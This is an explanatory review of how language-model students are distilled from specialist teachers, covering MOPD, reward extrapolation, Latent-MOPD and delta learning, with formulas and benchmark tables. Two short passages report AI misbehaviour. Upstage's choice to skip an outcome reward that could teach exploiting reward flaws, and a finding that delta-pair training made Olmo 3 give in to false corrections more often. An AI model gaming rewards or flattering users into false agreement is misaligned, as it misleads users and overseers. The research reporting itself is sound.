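1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples from every subject they care about.
2. They copy the result once for each subject and train each copy separately with reinforcement learning. The mathematics copy earns a reward for a correct answer, for example, and the software copy for code that passes its tests.
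3. They return to the model from the first stage, which is now the student. It writes an answer to each question, and the specialist in that subject scores every token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's, while the specialists stay fixed.

The specialists are same-origin teachers because they and the student start from the same checkpoint. They share the student's vocabulary and much of its style. Routing each training question to the right specialist is easy because the developers know which subject the question belongs to.

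The third stage is a form of on-policy distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) relates it to earlier work on imitation learning, in which an expert advises the learner on situations that the learner's own actions have led to. If a specialist rarely makes arithmetic slips, its written solutions contain few examples of how to recover from one. An on-policy student makes the slip itself during training, and the specialist scores what the student writes next. This takes more compute, because the student has to write new answers throughout every training run, while a teacher's texts can be reused for many runs.

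### How the specialist scores a token

For a question $x$ from subject $d$, let $y$ be the student's answer and $|y|$ its length in tokens. With $p_S$ for the student's probabilities and $p_d$ for the specialist's, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_S}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\sum_v p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_d(v \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where $v$ runs over the possible tokens and $y_{<t}$ is what the student wrote before position $t$. The inner sum is the reverse KL divergence. Ordinary distillation averages over the teacher's probabilities, so it mainly penalises a student for ruling out something the teacher might write. The reverse KL averages over the student's probabilities, so it mainly penalises the student for writing something the teacher would not.

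Suppose a specialist gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The first two each begin a different correct method, and the third is a mistake. The table compares two students that match the specialist imperfectly.

| Student's probabilities | Ordinary KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.63 |
| One third each | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The reverse KL is lower for the student that consistently uses one correct method, while the ordinary KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability, even though that student makes the mistake a third of the time.

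In their main version, Ma and colleagues estimate the loss from the one token that the student wrote at each position. They treat distillation as reinforcement learning in which each token has its own reward, called the advantage:

$$\hat A_t = \log p_d(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the student gave its token a probability of 0.5 and the specialist gives it 0.8, the advantage is 0.47 and training makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.30 and training makes it less likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for a whole answer, which doesn't identify the tokens that caused a failure.

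Each question goes to one specialist, so a student that matched them all perfectly could at most tie with the best teacher on each task. To do better, it has to apply what it learns in one subject to another, or learn from a training signal that doesn't come from the specialists.

### Results on Qwen3-30B-A3B

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with other ways of building one model for several subjects. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between the starting model and the specialists each method closed, averaged over the three subjects.

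| Model | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software repair | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist in each subject | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| MOPD student | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning on all subjects at once | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Weight merge, task arithmetic | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
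| Reinforcement learning on one subject after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Weight merge, equal average | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |

A weight merge needs no further training. If $\theta_0$ is the starting model's weights and $\theta_d$ those of specialist $d$, task arithmetic adds up the specialists' changes:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_d c_d\,(\theta_d - \theta_0)$$

An equal average of three specialists sets every $c_d$ to one third. Like the averaging in Merge-of-Thought, this shrinks any change that only one specialist made, which may be why the equal average closed only a third of the gap. Larger coefficients keep more of each change, but the changes can interfere with one another.

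The MOPD student closed between 91% and 95% of the gap in every subject. It beat the specialist on one of the five underlying tests, the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, by 1.7 points. Its lead over mixed reinforcement learning, in which one model trains on all subjects at once, is less certain than it appears from the last column, because nearly two-thirds of it comes from software repair, where 1.6 points is eight tasks out of 500 and each model attempted each task only once.

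Distillation was also quick. The student levelled off after about 25,000 answers in instruction following and 30,000 in software repair, while mixed reinforcement learning needed at least 150,000 in each. But each specialist had already trained on 150,000 to 175,000 answers of its own, so the whole procedure did not require less training.

### MiMo-V2-Flash and the size of the margins

The best evidence that an MOPD student can surpass its specialists comes from MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Ma and colleagues report these scores:

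| Test | Starting model | Specialist | Student | Student's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | −2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
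| τ²-Bench, telecom tasks | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |

The student beat the specialist on five of the seven tests. If the two were equally good and each test were a coin toss, the student would win at least five 23% of the time.

None of the five leads is clearly larger than chance would produce. The largest, 1.8 points on HMMT, is about half a problem out of 30. Ma and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each AIME problem. If they did the same on HMMT, luck in the individual attempts would give the difference between the two models a standard error of up to 1.7 points. A second training run might also come out differently. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) trained smaller students three times each and found standard deviations of 1.2 to 2.0 points in their AIME 2024 scores. Those students solved only about 41% of the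 problems, which leaves more room for variation than a score of 94%.

Some of the leads may also be real but have another cause. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains that, by default, training adds a second term to the advantage, based on a check of the finished answer:

$$\hat A_t = \log\frac{p_d(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \alpha\,\hat A_{\text{outcome}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the check counts. A verifier can therefore reward the student for correct answers that its specialist would be unlikely to write, and this alone could let the student surpass the specialist.

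In the same report, the student beat its best teacher on eight of 12 tests. On five of the 12, the best teacher was the starting model itself. The student's scores on two of those five still changed by about four points, rising on hard chat prompts and falling on creative writing. Changes of that size can evidently occur without a better teacher, through chance or training in other subjects. The student fell furthest behind on BrowseComp, a web search test, where it scored 45.4 and the specialist scored 51.7. It had started at 42.5, so it closed less than a third of the gap.

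### A stronger teacher from outside

If a student can absorb nearly everything its specialists know, a stronger teacher should improve it further. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and more capable model, and keeping everything else the same.

| Mathematics teacher | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.4 | 54.5 |
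| Same-origin specialist | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, scoring its 64 likeliest tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 |

With the outside teacher, the student ended up slightly worse at mathematics than before distillation. Training with this teacher broke down after about 18 steps when the loss covered the teacher's 64 most likely tokens instead of only the token the student wrote. With the same-origin specialist, both versions of the loss worked about equally well.

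The larger model was not a compatible teacher, even though it comes from the same developer and model family. The reverse KL between student and teacher started at about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the same-origin specialist. The student kept writing text to which the larger model assigned low probability, so most of the feedback was negative. Zhang points out that a negative score makes a token less likely but does not specify which token should replace it.

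Outside teachers sometimes give better results than this. Xie and colleagues trained a student of 1.7 billion parameters with 8-billion-parameter specialists made from a larger model in the same family. With MOPD, the student recovered 77% of the specialists' gains on a mixture of mathematics, instruction-following and database tasks, and 73% on three kinds of agent task, in which the model acts step by step in a simulated environment. Fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers recovered more of the gains, 93% and 99%, but caused more forgetting. On tests outside the specialists' subjects, the fine-tuned student lost 9.2 and 14.8 points, while the MOPD student lost 2.3 and 3.3.

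### Models finished with MOPD

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes distilling more than ten specialists into one model. DeepSeek compares the student's and specialist's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because estimates from single tokens made training unstable. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so storing every specialist's probabilities would take too much memory. DeepSeek instead stores each specialist's final-layer hidden states and computes the probabilities from them when needed.

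The Korean company Upstage used twelve specialists for Solar Open 2, a model with 250 billion parameters. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the specialists cover reasoning, agent tasks, and preferences such as safety and knowing when not to answer. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) note in *Branch and Consolidate* that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra adds an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher for areas that no specialist covers. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as other models trained with this method.

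Xie and colleagues name two other recent models, Step 3.5 Flash and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, whose developers instead fine-tuned the student on the specialists' written answers.

### Whether simpler methods do as well

MOPD can perform poorly in its basic form. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) trained specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following from a model with 3 billion parameters. Basic MOPD recovered only 36% of the specialists' gains, less than mixed reinforcement learning (49%) or task arithmetic (72%). The shortfall was largest in instruction following, which made up 20% of the questions but only 1% of the tokens in the training signal, because its answers are short and the loss gave every token equal weight. Dividing each answer's loss by its length, $|y|$, as in Ma and colleagues' loss, gives every answer equal weight instead. Gao and colleagues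 raised recovery to 83% by rebalancing the subjects, giving more weight to those furthest behind and refreshing the student's probabilities more often.

Xie and colleagues argue that the advantage of MOPD over offline training, which uses the specialists' written answers, comes mostly from how the methods are tuned. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and tuned each method separately. The choice of learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, changed offline training's score by up to 11.3 points, and its best rates were about five times higher than MOPD's. Keeping only the specialists' successful answers raised the share of their gains that offline training recovered by about seven points, although this filter needs a verifier. With a suitable learning rate and the filter, offline training recovered almost the same share as MOPD. MOPD took 15 to 23 times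 as many GPU-hours, not counting the time the specialists needed to write their answers.

They also revisited Gao and colleagues' experiment. With tuning, offline training on filtered answers now scored 32.1, compared with 32.6 for on-policy distillation. They chose the settings on the same tests they reported, which favours both methods.

MOPD kept a small advantage on tests outside the specialists' subjects, where its students lost an average of 2.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the offline students.

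Liang and colleagues reply that these comparisons use specialists that differ little from the student. Their own specialists went through large-scale fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and differ more. With these specialists, offline training on filtered answers recovered 11% of the six specialists' gains, basic MOPD recovered 30%, and their own recipe recovered 97%. They start the student from an average of the starting model and all the specialists, train it on questions that a specialist can answer but the starting model cannot, give each specialist equal weight, and use a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to limit forgetting. Starting from the original student instead of the average lowered recovery in the main stage from 91% to 71%.

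The reply has two weaknesses. Liang and colleagues trained their offline student at the same learning rate as their MOPD student, so a tuned version might do better than 11%. The specialists also beat the starting model by only 3.6 points on average, so small differences look large as percentages of that gain. For example, the recipe's lead over the best earlier method, 97% against 80%, is 0.6 points.

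Distillation also works well after merging. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialists in vision and language tasks, with equal weights and no training. The merged model scored 67.6 on average, about the same as the original model after 200 steps of MOPD. Training the merged model with 50 steps of MOPD raised its average to 69.8.

The next table gives the share of the specialists' gains that each method recovered. The studies calculate this share slightly differently, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

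| Study | Offline training | Best merge | Mixed reinforcement learning | Basic MOPD | Improved MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 82% | 86% | 88% | 94% | |
| Gao and colleagues | 13% | 72% | 49% | 36% | 83% |
| Xie and colleagues, 8-billion model, mixed subjects | 98% | 99% | 102% | 98% | |
| Liang and colleagues | 11% | 42% | | 30% | 97% |
| Chang and colleagues | | 81% | | 66% | 91% |

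For specialists that stay close to the student, a well-tuned method that needs little compute probably recovers about as much as MOPD. Merging is less dependable. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it recovered 99% of the gains in the 8-billion-parameter model but 87% in the smallest model, and it did worse when the specialists' subjects overlapped. For specialists that have drifted far from the student, an elaborate form of MOPD has the best results so far, though no one has compared it with a fully tuned offline student.

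Developers may have reasons to train specialists even if mixed reinforcement learning works equally well. Ma and colleagues point out that separate teams can train specialists at the same time, each with its own rewards and settings. If one run fails, only that specialist's training has to start again.

### Where the new skill comes from

On the seven tests in the MiMo table, reinforcement learning raised the specialists an average of 5.9 points above the starting model, and the student averaged 0.1 points higher than the specialists. On the 12 tests in the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, which include BrowseComp, the student averaged 0.2 points lower than the best teacher for each test. Whether the student beat its best teachers on average therefore depends on which tests are included, but on both sets nearly all of its improvement had already appeared in the specialists.

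The specialists learned from rewards rather than from a teacher. MiMo's coding specialist practised on more than 100,000 software tasks and earned rewards when its changes passed unit tests. The mixed models of Xie and colleagues are further evidence that the skill came from the rewards. They trained on the same kinds of reward without teachers, and at 4 and 8 billion parameters they matched or slightly outperformed the specialists.

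Ma and colleagues also repeated the procedure with their finished student as the new starting point. They trained new specialists from it in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled again.

| Model | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|
| First student | 0.937 |
| Second-round specialists | 1.030 |
| Second student | 0.986 |

On this scale, the original specialists are at 1. More reinforcement learning raised the new specialists above 1, and distillation passed on about half of their improvement. In instruction following, the second student beat the original specialist, averaging 87.6 to the specialist's 87.0, but its own teacher averaged 88.6. Repeating the cycle can therefore raise the student above its earlier teachers as long as reinforcement learning keeps producing better teachers.

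Distillation adds breadth. Chang and colleagues' student averaged 69.8 over all five subjects, compared with 68.4 for their strongest single specialist. Choosing the best teacher for each task would give a higher average, 70.9. The student beat only one specialist in that specialist's own subject, the one trained to understand physical surroundings, by 57.1 to 56.0.

Some developers accept this limit deliberately. An extra reward for correct answers might have let Solar Open 2 surpass its teachers, but Upstage left it out because it added cost and could teach the model to exploit flaws in the reward. Upstage's stated aim was "to match twelve already-strong specialists, not to out-train them". Other methods, such as reward extrapolation and Latent-MOPD, change the training target so that the student can surpass its specialists.

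## Students trained to go further than their teachers

Reward extrapolation gives the student a target beyond its specialist teachers. One student trained this way beat two specialists of its own size by one to two points on average. In delta learning, the student learns from the difference between two models. One student improved by about six points this way, even though neither model was clearly better than the student. Both methods can also amplify differences between models that are unrelated to skill.

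### Reward extrapolation

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, start from on-policy distillation. Let $p_T$, $p_S$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities of the teacher, the student and the model from which the student started. Minimising the reverse KL divergence is the same as maximising the average of $\log p_T(y) - \log p_S(y)$ over the student's answers $y$. Subtracting $\log p_0(y)$ from both terms changes nothing, and gives

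$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_S}\left[\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_0(y)}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \,\|\, p_0)$$

This is a standard objective in reinforcement learning, with a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward is positive for text that the teacher finds likelier than the starting model does. Ordinary distillation gives the reward and the penalty equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$, and the best possible student then satisfies

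$$\log p_S = \log p_T + (\lambda - 1)\,(\log p_T - \log p_0) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the student copies the teacher. With a larger $\lambda$, it continues past the teacher in the direction in which the teacher moved. Yang and colleagues call this version ExOPD.

For example, suppose only two tokens are possible. The starting model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, and the teacher gives them 0.60 and 0.40.

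| $\lambda$ | Token the teacher raised | Token the teacher lowered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1 (teacher) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.25 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

If the first token is correct, the student at $\lambda = 1.25$ is better than its teacher. If the second is correct, the teacher's training moved the probabilities in the wrong direction, and the student moves them further. Extrapolation therefore helps only if the teacher's training moved probabilities mostly in the right direction.

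When reinforcement learning with a KL penalty reaches its best solution, the log ratio of the trained model to the starting model equals the original reward, up to scale and a constant. Raising $\lambda$ then has the same effect as repeating the teacher's training with a weaker penalty. But Yang and colleagues trained their specialists with no KL penalty, so in their experiments the log ratio is only a rough substitute for the reward.

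### Results with two specialists

The student was Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode switched off. Yang and colleagues made two specialists from it, one with 500 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics and the other with 300 steps on coding. They then trained the original model for 50 steps with both specialists as teachers. The table shows averages over four mathematics competitions and three coding tests.

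| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Specialist in the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| Weight merge with extrapolation | 45.0 | 62.6 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.4 | 60.6 |
| ExOPD, $\lambda = 1.25$ | 47.7 | 62.0 |

The ExOPD student beat the relevant specialist on all seven tests, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. Its average lead in mathematics was 1.7 points, and random variation between attempts would give that lead a standard error of at most about 1.1 points. Winning on every test makes chance a less likely explanation, although Yang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using the same tests.

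Combining the specialists added nothing, so the gain came from extrapolation. Students trained with ExOPD on a single specialist scored 48.0 in mathematics and 62.1 in coding, slightly more than the student trained on both. The best model in coding was made without further training, by averaging the specialists' weights and moving the average further from the starting model's weights.

The specialists might have scored lower than their students only because they needed more training. Yang and colleagues trained the mathematics specialist for another 100 steps, but its score rose only to 46.9, still below the 48.0 of its own ExOPD student. After 1,200 steps, the mathematics specialist passed that student with 51.9, and the coding specialist scored 63.1. A new student trained from both scored 52.5 in mathematics and 64.4 in coding. The student's lead in mathematics had shrunk to 0.6 points,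 which could be due to chance, but its lead in coding had grown from 0.8 to 1.3.

At $\lambda = 1.5$, training could become unstable and scores fell. Extrapolation magnifies large ratios most, even where they have little to do with skill. Suppose the starting model gives an odd token a probability of 0.01% and the teacher gives it 1%. The student's target is then about 3% at $\lambda = 1.25$ and 9% at $\lambda = 1.5$. Yang and colleagues also found that answers grew longer as $\lambda$ rose, possibly because the log ratio favours longer answers.

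### Extrapolation with outside teachers

In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ExOPD with single teachers that were not copies of the student. They also proposed their own method, SD-OPD. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Teacher | Student (parameters) | Teacher's score | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD | SD-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
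| Qwen3-4B | 1.7 billion | 62.0 | 42.9 | 47.1 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.7 billion | 73.8 | 43.2 | 45.0 | 53.1 |
| MiMo-7B | 1.7 billion | 70.2 | 50.7 | 44.4 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 billion | 73.8 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 billion | 73.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 76.1 |

ExOPD improved on ordinary distillation in four of the five settings, but no ExOPD student reached its teacher's level. With MiMo-7B, the only teacher from another developer, ExOPD scored 6.3 points lower than ordinary distillation. When the teacher is a different model, the log ratio includes what the teacher learned in training and every other difference between the teacher and the student's starting point. Yang and colleagues found that ExOPD works better with a larger teacher if the ratio compares the teacher with its own earlier checkpoint, but developers often don't release that checkpoint.

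SD-OPD instead uses the student's own history. It compares the current student with the pretrained model it was built from to find which tokens have become more likely. Training reinforces those changes only where the teacher's probabilities point in the same direction, and the student's past changes determine how strongly. The method separates direction from strength because the teacher and student disagreed about 3.5 times as much on style and formatting tokens as on mathematical ones, which means that much of ordinary distillation goes into matching style.

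SD-OPD's 8-billion-parameter student scored 2.3 points higher on average than its much larger teacher and beat it on four of the six tests. The student probably had some of this skill already. Like the student of Yang and colleagues, it has a long-reasoning mode that the researchers had switched off, and training may have brought part of that ability back. The teacher was still necessary, because when the researchers removed its check in an experiment with the smallest student, that student gave answers of about six tokens and scored zero on every test.

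### Matching the teachers' internal states

Latent-MOPD also aims past its specialists, but it does so by giving the student more to copy. Fang and colleagues train the student to match each specialist's hidden states, the internal signals from which it computes its probabilities, as well as the probabilities themselves. At each token, the loss compares the hidden states of the student, $z_S$, and the specialist, $z_T$, after scaling both to length 1:

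$$L_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{1}{d}\left\|\frac{z_S}{\|z_S\|} - \frac{z_T}{\|z_T\|}\right\|^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in a hidden state. The comparison covers only the last three of 28 layers, where the specialists differ most from the student. Training begins with hidden states and gradually shifts to probabilities. After $u$ updates with a given specialist, the full loss is

$$L = \min\!\left(1, \tfrac{u}{10}\right) L_{\text{token}} + \max\!\left(0, 1-\tfrac{u}{10}\right) L_{\text{hidden}}$$

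so from the eleventh update onwards the student learns only from that specialist's probabilities. Keeping both terms at full weight throughout gave lower scores on eight of the nine tests.

The student, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, beat the best teacher on five tests. Its largest lead was on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, where it scored 66.3 against 61.8, a difference a little over twice its standard error. It led by 3.7 points on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, by 3.1 on a stricter check of the same programs, and by 2.5 and 1.5 on the other two tests. The whole procedure used 7,936 answers written by the student, with no true labels and no verifier, so the new information came from the specialist teachers.

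Hidden states are probably not the main reason that the student surpassed its teachers. A student trained only on the specialists' probabilities also beat them on three of those five tests. Averaging the three specialists' weights gave 64.9 on MBPP, against 62.0 for the best specialist and 65.7 for the full method. All three specialists, including those for mathematics and logic, scored higher on MBPP than the starting model, and their improvements may partly add up.

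Matching hidden states can also make a student much worse. Fang and colleagues tested a version that used hidden states from every layer and no probabilities. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 84.1% to 91.7% when each update contained questions from one subject, but fell to 9.8% by step 30 when each update mixed the three subjects. The small student also failed to match larger teachers. With three specialists of 7 billion parameters, Latent-MOPD closed about a quarter of the gap, and the student scored 57.9 on MBPP, compared with 83.7 for the best teacher.

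### Speech tokens that every teacher got wrong

Xie and colleagues trained a speech-recognition student that outperformed the best teacher for each task without using extrapolation or hidden states. They used reinforcement learning to train four teachers from one base model. Three specialised in Mandarin, Chinese dialects and English respectively, and the fourth learned from all the languages together. The reward for a transcript was $e^{-2E}$, where $E$ is its error rate, so a perfect transcript received 1 and one with 10% errors received 0.82.

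The next table gives average error rates over seven test sets. The streaming version of the model transcribes speech in short chunks as it arrives.

| Model | Complete recordings | Streaming |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.70% | 5.74% |
| Best teacher per task | 4.59% | 5.37% |
| Student, one teacher per language | 4.46% | 5.25% |
| Student, two teachers per language | 4.47% | 5.21% |
| Student, three teachers per language | 4.45% | 5.18% |

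On complete recordings, the student trained by three teachers beat the best teacher on six of the seven test sets and tied on the other. Its largest gain was on Mandarin subdialects, where the error rate fell from 4.40% to 4.08%. But a student with one teacher per language did almost as well, so extra teachers account for little of the improvement. The extra teachers helped slightly more in streaming, where the model has less context and its predictions are less certain.

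Xie and colleagues found that a "non-negligible" share of tokens were wrong in every teacher's transcript but right in the student's. The student therefore did more than choose among its teachers' answers. Xie and colleagues do not report how many tokens every teacher got right and the student got wrong.

Longer training is another possible cause. The student trained for 20,000 steps and the teachers for at most 6,000. Xie and colleagues do not test whether the teachers would catch up with more training. The form of the feedback may matter too. Reinforcement learning gave the teachers one reward for each transcript, while the student received a full set of probabilities for every token. Born-again networks made a similar gain by learning from the soft labels of a single teacher.

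### Learning from the difference between two weak models

ExOPD needs a teacher that is better than the student's starting point. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) proposes that a student can also learn from two models that are no better than itself, as long as one is better than the other. The student learns to prefer the better model's answers to the worse model's. It can then surpass both, even though fine-tuning on the better model's answers would make it worse.

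They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. For each question there is a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_S(y_c)}{p_0(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_S(y_r)}{p_0(y_r)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ controls how far the student moves from its starting point $p_0$. Suppose one model, $C$, writes every preferred answer and another, $R$, writes every rejected one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the reward which best explains these preferences is the log ratio of the two models' probabilities. The ideal student is then

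$$p_S(y) \propto p_0(y)\left(\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This resembles the formula for ExOPD, except that the difference now comes from two other models. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the student gives the right one a probability of 0.6, model $C$ gives it 0.5 and model $R$ gives it 0.3. With $\beta = 1$, the student's probability rises to 0.78, whereas copying $C$ would lower it to 0.5. If $C$ and $R$ make the same mistake equally often, the ratio of their probabilities for it is 1, so the mistake has no effect, whereas averaging the two models would preserve it.

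Geng and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a deliberately trivial feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training the model to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised it to 81.1, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1.

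### Delta learning at scale

For their main test, Geng and colleagues used the version of Tülu 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, from just before its preference training. For that step, the original developers had used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to rank the answers. Geng and colleagues instead used pairs of small models and always preferred the larger one's answer. The table gives average scores over 11 tests. The student's average before this training was 57.2.

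| Preferred model (score) | Rejected model (score) | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion (57.5) | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion (55.5) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion (45.8) | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

All three students beat both of their teachers on average, and the best one matched the result of the expensive data. The teachers were still stronger in some areas. The larger Qwen model scored 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while the student rose only from 31.2 to 42.6. The best student finished above that teacher on seven tests, but it had started above it on four of them. The clearest case is the Llama pair on school mathematics, where the student rose from 76.0 to 81.5 and its better teacher scored 75.7.

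The difference in quality between the two models matters more than their absolute quality. Geng and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven Qwen models, using GPT-4o to score the models' answers from 1 to 5. The student's gain grew until the difference in scores reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two pairs made the student worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model for the preferred answers and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model for the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suggest that training the student away from answers much better than its own may have suppressed good behaviour.

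### Why two weak models can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning works in a simple setting with yes-or-no questions. Each question is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the right answer depends on which side of a plane the point is on. Every model has its own direction, and its accuracy depends on the angle between this direction and the true one, which is perpendicular to the plane. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, the angles are 36°, 54° and 72°.

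Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the three angles, and let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the parts of each model's direction that are at right angles to the truth, which represent its errors. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

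The left side, 0.096 in this example, is the useful signal. The right side measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. Errors in random directions are almost at right angles when there are many dimensions, so with 2,000 dimensions the right side is typically only about 0.013. Geng and colleagues prove the more cautious result that at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student.

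However, the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all the errors are at right angles, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% accuracy, and with unlimited training it would fall to 57%, below both teachers. So the theory explains why the student can improve, but not why Tülu 3 gained six points. Real language models also tend to share mistakes, so their errors are unlikely to point in random directions.

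### Replications, failures and side effects

Developers have adopted delta learning in released models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained on both delta pairs and pairs judged by GPT-4.1, because the two kinds of data improved different skills. The preferred responses in the delta pairs came from Qwen3-32B, which is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, so this doesn't test whether a student can surpass its teachers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using similar pairs for a model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Accuracy at first fell below that of the starting checkpoint, but the developers corrected this by switching off the mechanism that spreads tokens evenly across the subnetworks.

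Geng and colleagues repeated their result with a second student, OLMo 2, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0. But Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, could not reproduce the benefit with other students and pairs of models. They trained six models to prefer Qwen3-4B's answers to Qwen3-0.6B's. Three got worse, and the others improved little or not at all. Data from many models, ranked by an AI judge, improved all six. For a small OLMo 2 model, the judged data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 on average.

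They attribute the failure to shortcuts. Suppose the preferred model uses some feature of style, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the rejected model in a share $p_r$. A student that looked only at this feature could pick out the preferred answer with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the shares are 80% and 30%, this is 75%, and collecting more answers from the same two models doesn't lower it. The student can then satisfy the training objective by writing more bullet points. With many models, the preferred answer sometimes comes from one that uses bullet points often and sometimes from one that doesn't, so the shortcut is less reliable. Curci and colleagues found that using more models helped most students even without a judge. In this setting, variety among the teachers helps keep the student from learning their habits.

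A student can also pick up habits that don't show in any single answer. Blank and colleagues asked Olmo 3 factual questions, waited for a correct answer and then told the model it was wrong. It gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Training on the delta pairs alone raised the rate to 35%, although the data contained no examples of a model giving in to false corrections. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student had learned from that difference too. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers lowered the rate to 0.6%.

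## Experiments in which the student stays at or below its teachers

A student that learns only from a better teacher usually stays below it. Small models trained to imitate ChatGPT's answers in 2023 learned its style but little of its knowledge. In later pretraining experiments, students larger than their teacher beat it, but they lost this advantage if they kept learning from it. When each model in a series learns only from the previous one's output, the models get steadily worse.

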